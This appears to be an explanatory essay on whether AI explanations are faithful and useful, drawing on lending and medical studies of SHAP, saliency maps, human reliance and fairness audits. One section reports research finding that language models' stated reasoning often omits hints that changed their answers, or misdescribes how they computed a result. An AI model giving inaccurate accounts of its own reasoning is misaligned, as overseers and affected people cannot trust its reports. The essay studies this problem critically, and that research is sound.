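Even the format of an input can change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a lending example in which grouping ages into ranges makes age look less important to one applicant's result than using her exact age does. A bank could use this to play down the role of age without changing its model.

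Some explanations of images also depend on a reference. A popular method called integrated gradients starts from a reference image, often all black, and adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as that image gradually changes into the real one. Mattioli and colleagues point out that the method can explain an image only in relation to the reference.

Banks could largely solve this problem by stating the comparison they used. For example, a bank could写 "Compared with the average approved applicant, your income lowered your score by 45 points and your debt lowered it by 15", which somebody with access to the model can check. A regulator could also set the comparison in advance, so that banks could not pick one after seeing the results.

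### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens with methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the output. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess the labels of new ones.

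Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, produced clearly different maps after these changes. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but people could still make out the bird from the original picture in the map. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the model. A doctor might find a neat outline around a tumour convincing even if the network had learned nothing.

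*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this finding by showing that the result of the weight test depends on the images and the task. When the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test. A failure may reflect the choice of images as well as the method. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the model and still misdescribe it.

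Another common test removes the inputs that an explanation names and measures how much worse the model does. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues object in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that explanation methods often highlight inputs that are unrelated to the outcome but that the model needs to perform well. For example, the month of a loan application may have nothing to do with repayment, but if December bonuses make incomes look higher than they are, a good model will use the month to correct for this. The explanation "You applied in December" would then be faithful to the model, but it would puzzle an applicant and could mislead people about what makes borrowers repay.

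Tests can also be circular. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that one score for judging refusal notices of a fixed length ranks them exactly as the Wells Fargo method's own shares do. A bank that chose its reasons with this method and then checked them with this score would always get the highest result. An independent test has to start from what the explanation is used for, for instance by checking whether changing the named factor would have changed the decision.

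### What it means when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the explanations disagreed. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against.

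Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the proportion of the top *k* inputs that two explanations share:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

*T*<sub>a</sub> and *T*<sub>b</sub> are the two sets of top inputs. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same refused application, and the two runs had none of their top three factors in common, so they would score 0 out of 3.

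The methods often disagreed. On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked a neural network's seven inputs in roughly opposite orders for some people. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the importance of patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from two other methods, which rank individual pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

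In a final study, about 25 people saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and were asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

These samples are small, and explanations can disagree without any of them being false, as the different figures for the refused loan did. It is more worrying that people who use these tools professionally treated the outputs as competing answers to the same question and had no sound way to choose between them.

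### What the impossibility results prove

Suppose a model scores people on income alone. It gives 20 points to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 60 to a reference person who earns £50,000, so income's Shapley share is −40. The share would be the same whether the score rose steadily between the two incomes or dipped just above £30,000 before rising. An extra £1,000 would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second, so the applicant can't tell from the share whether earning slightly more would help.

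*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares it produces add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the reference. It is linear if it treats each input separately when the model just adds up separate effects. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

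Imagine someone who uses only the shares to judge whether a small rise in income would lower the score. Sensitivity is the chance that they notice when it would, and specificity is the chance that they correctly say it wouldn't. In the worst case,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

and a coin toss already reaches 1. The proof relies on two assumptions:

- The input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the reference data include values outside the small range in question.
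- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere.

Reasonably large neural networks satisfy the second assumption but linear models don't, and for linear models the standard methods give the right answer. The theorem also shows only that some possible model would mislead the user, and the bank's model might not.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour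 near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The practical lesson is to test the model directly. To find out whether an extra £1,000 would help an applicant, the bank can add £1,000 and run the model again. Harder questions may need many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A bank can easily do that many, but an applicant who has only a letter has no way to run the model.

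*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of a model's inputs by importance cannot always be faithful to the model, stable when a bank retrains it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input without ties. If salary and bonus rise and fall together, one model may rely mainly on salary and an equally good one mainly on bonus. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then be wrong about one of them unless it leaves salary and bonus tied.

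Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, and trained 25 versions of a model that differed only through chance. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 applicants refused, the top reason depended on which version supplied it. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent contained related inputs whose order of importance changed noticeably with retraining. But they found no such instability in 32,581 real loans from the company Lending Club, because the related inputs in that data differed clearly in importance. The problem arises only when inputs are both closely related and about equally important.

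They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more versions of the model. In the simulation, this made every applicant's top reason stable, with some ties. However, if only one version scored the applicant, the average mostly describes models that were not used in the refusal. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so averaged reasons would fit that rule best if the bank also averaged the scores.

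### When the bank chooses the explanation

Much of this uncertainty is harmless when everyone wants the same thing. A company building a tool to detect skin cancer and the doctors who will use it both benefit from finding its faults. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, as opposed to an adversarial one, where the two sides' interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation that nobody will challenge.

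"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" argues that a bank explaining a credit decision can influence the explanation without saying anything false. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. On a standard German credit dataset, the paper found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model, meaning that they changed its decision, also worked for another model that had made the same decision. In an invented example, comparing a person only with members of their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the importance from one input to another.

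Bordt and colleagues think that having someone inspect the bank's explanations would make the explanations redundant. An inspector would need to be able to run the model to check them, and anyone who can run the model can test it directly for whatever problem they suspect.

That argument is persuasive about inspectors but less so about applicants, who can't run the model. Once an inspector has confirmed that average debt would have reversed the refusal, the applicant can safely act on that finding. Bordt and colleagues also say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. The loan example supports this, but a bank still can't say whatever it likes, because each specific statement about the model is either true or false.

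The bank could still choose whichever true explanation suits it best. Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying which comparison explanations must use and requiring lenders to keep a copy of the model that made each decision. Bordt and colleagues wrote before the CJEU had confirmed the right to an explanation, and while the AI Act was still a draft. Their argument is a stronger objection to laws that let the lender choose the explanation than to a right to an explanation.

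Afroogh and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, argue more broadly in a 2026 position paper that explanations of complex models are either faithful but too intricate for most people, or simple but unfaithful. They say experts should verify a system's outputs instead. Their criticism fits attempts to summarise a whole model well, but not narrower explanations such as the statement about average debt.

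### Whether language models report their own reasons

A large language model's written reasons are harder to assess, because no calculation connects them to the answer. Researchers usually test them by adding something to the input that influences the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. A bank could add the line "The branch manager expects to refuse this one" to applications. If the line turned approvals into refusals and the model cited only debt, its stated reasons would be unfaithful, even if they sounded sensible.

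Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran tests like this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one, they made option A the right answer to every example question. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Afroogh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that written reasoning often doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

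Later models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two such models hints, for example that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. These rates may not apply to the much stronger models released since.

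These low rates are compatible with the more favourable finding by Mayne and colleagues, that models' explanations help to predict their answers in similar cases, because the studies measured different things. An explanation that cites "high debt" could help to predict most of a model's refusals but leave out the branch manager's remark that decided this one. That omission matters more to the person refused than how well the explanation predicts other refusals.

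Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms try to avoid relying on the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace the steps that led to particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1. The answer was right, but the explanation did not match the steps the researchers had traced.

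Such work can show that an explanation is false, and researchers can test their findings by altering an internal step to see whether the answer changes. It can't yet give a full account of a decision. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. The substitute model may also work differently from the original. Tracing a decision on a loan application with a full credit history would be much harder than tracing a sum.

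A bank that uses a language model to assess applications should therefore treat the model's written reasons as hypotheses. If the stated reason is high debt, staff can lower the debt figure, run the application several times and see whether the decision changes. This can confirm that debt affected the decision, but it can't rule out other influences that nobody thought to test.

### Which legal duties need a faithful explanation

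Defenders of post-hoc methods can fairly reply that programs can calculate Shapley values exactly for models made of decision trees. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that, for any model with six groups of inputs, an exact calculation needs only 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 runs per reference person. Exact calculation removes the kind of random variation that Hwang and colleagues found, but somebody must still choose the reference.

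Approximate explanations can also be good enough for debugging. The students who saw snow highlighted behind the wolves could have tested that explanation on a photograph without snow, and they would have lost only a little time if it was wrong. An applicant who gets a wrong explanation may not find out until they are refused again.

The law asks for explanations in both kinds of situation, so the required standard differs:

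| Duty | What has to be true | Whether an approximation could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Only if it is right about this case |
| US reasons for refusing credit | Factors the lender actually considered or scored | Not for the factors, though their order may depend on the comparison |
| AI Act, Article 86 | System's role and main elements of the decision | It can be incomplete but not false |
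| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information that helps staff interpret and oversee the system | Sometimes, if staff know its limits |
| Notice that an organisation used AI | The fact of its use | No explanation of the output needed |

The entries for the AI Act partly follow Sovrano and colleagues, who hold that explanations must leave out irrelevant inputs under Article 86, but that this is only preferable under Articles 13 and 14. The looser standard makes sense for a loan officer looking for mistakes, who loses a few minutes if the explanation includes an irrelevant input but may miss an error if it omits a relevant one.

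Other duties, such as letting applicants correct their data or publishing error rates, don't depend on explaining outputs. The bank's disclosures must still be true, but people can check them against records and test results.

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still misstate why a decision was made. If the loan officer ignored the score and refused the applicant because of a gap in their payslips, a letter listing exact Shapley shares would give the wrong reason for the refusal.

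## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

Even if the bank's explanations are accurate and a loan officer reads one before each decision, they improve the officer's decisions only if they change which scores the officer follows. O'Shaughnessy writes that people expect explanations to help users learn when to trust an output, when to question it and when to intervene. Researchers have often tested this by giving some people an AI system's advice and others the same advice with an explanation.

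### What warranted trust requires

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines both in terms of a "contract", which is something specific the system should do, such as predict missed repayments. A system is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep to the contract and accept the risk that it won't. For example, a loan officer who trusts the system accepts the risk that an applicant with a high score may still default.

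On this account, trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's trustworthiness, so that making the system worse would reduce the trust. If an officer trusts a model because its screen looks professional, that trust is unwarranted, since the bank could put a much worse model behind the same screen and the officer would trust it just as much. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, damage the model, and measure their trust again.

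Warranted trust can come from a good record in realistic tests. It can also come from the system's reasoning if, as Mattioli and colleagues put it, the user understands that reasoning and finds it sound. A new loan officer who doesn't know what predicts default can't judge whether a points table is sound, so the table gives the officer no warranted trust, however easy it is to read. Explanations should also be able to reduce trust. An experienced officer should become suspicious if an explanation shows that a model takes points off for a long history of repaid loans.

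Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People can rely on a system too much without trusting it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions that they may do this to avoid responsibility for a decision. A survey about trust therefore cannot show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

In this invented example, a loan officer approves or refuses 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 70 of them:

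| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 65 |
| Right advice rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 10 |
| All advice accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 75 |

Because of the explanations, the officer accepts 15 more recommendations, but 10 of them are wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 75. The officer might still report trusting the model more and finding the explanations helpful.

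More generally, if *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *c* is the share of wrong advice that they correct, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,c$$

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI raises *a* and lowers *c*. A useful experiment therefore measures both and compares people who see explanations with people who get the same advice without them.

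### Experiments before language models became common

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula that produced the predictions, which added up either two or eight facts about each apartment.

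People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on typical apartments. To test whether people could spot a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

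This is probably because the formula distracted them. When the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. These results weaken the argument that readable models help staff catch mistakes. However, a loan officer who uses the same points table for years may learn more from it than a member of the public does in a single session.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow the AI more would therefore improve their results, and the AI would have done even better alone. Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to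 answer logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test.

On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted. On any task, no type of explanation was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as in the loan example. For the book reviews, it helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

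Professionals can also miss what an explanation reveals. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case notes and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave them advice from an ordinary AI model and from deliberately biased ones, and half the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the advice. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

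| Source of advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They still did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. The study does not rule out a benefit of up to about 7 points, but that would be less than the 11 points lost to biased advice. Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

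### What the combined evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

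Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In the same researchers' experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

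Their result for explanations compares different experiments, so differences between tasks could have hidden a small benefit. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compared people who received AI advice with and without explanations, 7,706 in total. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would beat about 54 per cent of people without them, instead of 50 per cent. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was only 0.05 and could have been due to chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly from one another, though some individual studies do find a difference. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Chen and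 colleagues tested highlights and similar cases on two tasks, and only the similar cases improved people's overall performance.

Explanations may work better when people find out whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. When people got explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate is also consistent with no benefit.

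Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues did give feedback after each review, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the AI's stated confidence. Doctors can also ignore feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Doctors kept treating those patients more often, even when the results showed that the treatment worked for nobody. Feedback is harder to provide in lending, because defaults may take months or years to appear and a bank rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

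### Explanations from language models

Most of the earlier experiments used highlights or lists of important inputs. A language model can instead write an argument for its advice, and recent trials of such arguments are more encouraging.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, while others were shown one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no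 explanation.

The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning may have done better partly because they also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in about 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. The radiologists' advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong, but this excluded many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference.

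Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not clearly support this. Radiologists who saw such reasoning accepted 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses, compared with between 25 and 31 per cent for those who saw little or no explanation. Radiologists given the list of five did much worse, choosing a wrong first suggestion in 63 per cent of cases when the reasons given were correct and 80 per cent when they were not. The list apparently made doctors less likely to think again, even though it offered them alternatives.

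*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) returned to the LSAT, where Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations. The AI alone answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was

$$0.6\times 62.5\%+0.4\times 27.5\%=48.5\%$$

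People who also saw explanations from a language model scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI alone. They corrected more of its mistakes than any other group, but fewer than half. By the same formula, they must have accepted more than 87 per cent of its right answers. They also gave the highest trust ratings, so in this case trust and accuracy rose together.

### When explanations are most useful

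Explanations suit LSAT questions because each question contains everything a person needs to check the argument. Checking someone else's argument is often easier than working out the answer from scratch. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on bad advice when it is more worthwhile to check it.

The same should apply to a loan officer. Suppose the officer expects one recommendation in ten to be wrong, and each mistake costs the bank £500. A check that always finds the mistake is then worth up to £50 of staff time per recommendation (0.1 × £500). An explanation such as "Repayments would take 45 per cent of income, including £700 a month on existing debts" is quick to check, because the officer can open the credit file and do the division. "Debt lowered the score by 22.5 points" takes more work to check, because the officer would have to run the model again.

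Expertise helps when the explanation points to something the expert can judge. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, cited in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the areas behind its advice than when it gave the advice alone. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and decide whether it contains a lesion. But similar highlights barely helped 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding highlights raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

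Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as separate from teaching people about the system, because it gets them to consider the evidence themselves. In the third apartment experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments had. This comparison is between experiments, so it is only suggestive, but *Is That Clear?* cites other evidence that encouraging people to deliberate reduces over-reliance.

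The same research found that people tend to rate these methods less favourably. A bank that asks its loan officers which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that leads to worse decisions.

### Building trust

Explanations probably do increase trust, as many guidelines assume. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Increased trust is a weak reason to require explanations by law, because trust is only desirable if the system deserves it. Atf and Lewis also say the aim should be lasting trustworthiness, not immediate trust.

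A bank could test whether its explanations produce warranted trust by running the experiment Jacovi and colleagues propose. It would give some officers explanations from its real model and others explanations from a deliberately weakened one, using past applications so that no customer was affected. If both groups trusted their model equally, the explanations would be falsely reassuring the officers.

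### Helping people oversee AI

Human oversight is a stronger reason to require explanations, and it is why the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output. This oversight is difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

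An explanation can reduce such errors only if the overseer reads it at the right moment. In interviews for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician working in HIV care expected to open an explanation when the AI's prediction conflicted with their own impression, but probably not otherwise. A clinician who does this will miss the cases where they and the AI make the same mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's abilities. Good explanations contributed to this, along with other factors. But in three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when they were short of time or found the explanations very reassuring.

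The evidence supports requiring deployers to show that oversight works, whether or not they use explanations. A bank could add test applications with deliberately wrong scores to its officers' work and count how many they catch with and without explanations. If officers caught 40 per cent without explanations and 50 per cent with them, about 400 test applications with explanations and 400 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. If explanations made no difference, the bank could ask officers to record their own view before seeing the score, or give them more time for each case.

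Explanations that don't help an officer judge when to rely on the AI might still matter to a refused applicant, who wants to know the reasons for the decision.

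## Do explanations reveal unfair treatment?

Guidelines often ask for explainability and fairness together. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also discussed fairness. People who link the two may mean that explanations help auditors find discrimination, help decision-makers correct it, or help the people affected notice it. These claims need separate evidence, because an auditor who compares thousands of explanations may see a pattern that an applicant who sees only their own cannot.

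### Unfairness without a protected trait

The law restricts discrimination based on protected traits, such as religion, sex or race. A model can use a protected trait directly or through a stand-in, such as a postcode where most residents share a religion. Either can lead to unequal error rates, where the model is wrong more often about one group, for example by refusing loans to a larger share of its members who would have repaid.

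Suppose a bank builds a new model that gives everyone 60 points, takes off 20 for living in the north of the city, and approves scores of at least 50. It ignores religion. The bank trained it to copy the past decisions of loan officers, who avoided the north. In fact, 80 per cent of applicants would repay, whichever area they live in and whichever of two religious groups they belong to. A hundred people from each group apply:

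| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the south | 80 | 30 |
| Live in the north | 20 | 70 |
| Approved | 80% | 30% |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 20% | 70% |
| Religion's share of any score | 0 | 0 |

Compared with an applicant from the south, every refused applicant has the same Shapley shares: −20 for postcode and 0 for religion. These figures are accurate, but only a comparison of the two groups shows that the bank turns away 70 per cent of the reliable borrowers in group B and 20 per cent of those in group A.

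A zero weight on a protected trait is therefore not evidence that a model is fair, and a model that gives the trait some weight may still be fair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of college admission tests. Students who can afford coaching and retakes get higher scores, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that uses students' group membership can adjust for this, while one that ignores it may underrate the poorer group.

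Sometimes groups differ in the outcome a model is meant to predict. If 80 per cent of group A would repay a loan but only 50 per cent of group B would, a model that made no errors would approve the groups at those unequal rates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites proofs that several common measures of fairness cannot all hold when groups differ in this way. Somebody has to decide which measure matters most, and an explanation of the model cannot settle that.

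### What researchers have claimed

Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles published since 2016 and found seven typical claims about explainability and fairness. The broadest is that explanations help achieve fairness. The other six are that explanations help people measure unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, feel more fairly treated, and build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

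Deck and colleagues conclude that many of these claims are vague, lack a moral argument for the kind of fairness they assume, or overstate what the methods can do. One text called understanding a system's logic a "precondition" for its fairness, although anyone with the results can compare approval rates without understanding the model. Some articles treated a low weight on a protected trait as a guarantee of equal approval rates, but the two-group example shows that it isn't one.

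The survey analyses arguments and does not measure how often explanations have made decisions fairer. Its main search dates from September 2022. It describes explanations as one of many tools for dealing with unfairness.

### How explanations can help an auditor

*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) is more optimistic and finds that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. It describes research on models that predicted whether young offenders would commit another crime. Using LIME, the researchers saw that the models relied largely on static variables (facts about a person that don't change) when these were available. They could then try ways of reducing the bias and check the results.

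Feature attributions would also help in the two-group example, once an auditor had found the gap in approval rates by counting. They would show that postcode accounts for all of the gap. The auditor could then check whether postcode predicts repayment, find that it doesn't, and ask the bank to remove it from the model. In a model with hundreds of inputs, this could save a lot of searching.

Explanations can also reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show up in approval rates. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to. The bank approves both, but its model adds more points for the first applicant's income and subtracts more for the second's debt. For instance, both might start with 60 points. The first gains 15 for income and loses 10 for debt, scoring 65, while the second gains only 5 and loses 15, scoring 50. With slightly more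 debt, the second applicant could be rejected. Comparing the scores would be enough to reveal the unequal treatment, but the attributions, meaning the points for each factor, would also show where it came from.

### Whether decision-makers correct biased advice

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people in the United States predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The researchers took real loan records, added an invented gender for each borrower, and trained models that were biased against women. Some participants got advice from a model that used gender directly, and others from a model that used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In each set of ten borrowers, the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women.

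Explanations made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was when it used university. With both models, people who saw explanations approved fewer women, relative to men, than people who saw only the predictions. Some apparently took the negative weight on a women's college as a sign that the college was poor, including one who wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

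The researchers then warned participants that the model failed a US rule of thumb, under which a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80 per cent of the advantaged group's. The warnings led people who had explanations from the university model to approve more women, but their decisions were not statistically significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor warnings. The warnings seem mainly to have undone the effect of the explanations.

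Goyal and colleagues made women in the data less likely to repay on time, to imitate a history of discrimination. As a result, approving fewer women made participants' predictions more accurate. Calling those decisions less fair depends on treating the repayment records as a product of past bias. Participants in every condition still made fairer decisions than the model alone.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its advice. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. In line with stereotypes, the AI wrongly labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Everyone got the same advice, but for some the explanation highlighted words that seemed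 relevant to the job, such as "faculty", while for others it highlighted gendered words, such as "husband".

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often people took professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

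The differences in accuracy were not significant. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the advice when they saw gendered words than job-related ones. They changed more women from teacher to professor, whether or not the change was right. This narrowed the gender gap by shifting errors between groups, but people did not get better at spotting wrong advice. Job-related words widened the gap. A biased model may therefore do more harm when its explanations look relevant than when they openly mention gender.

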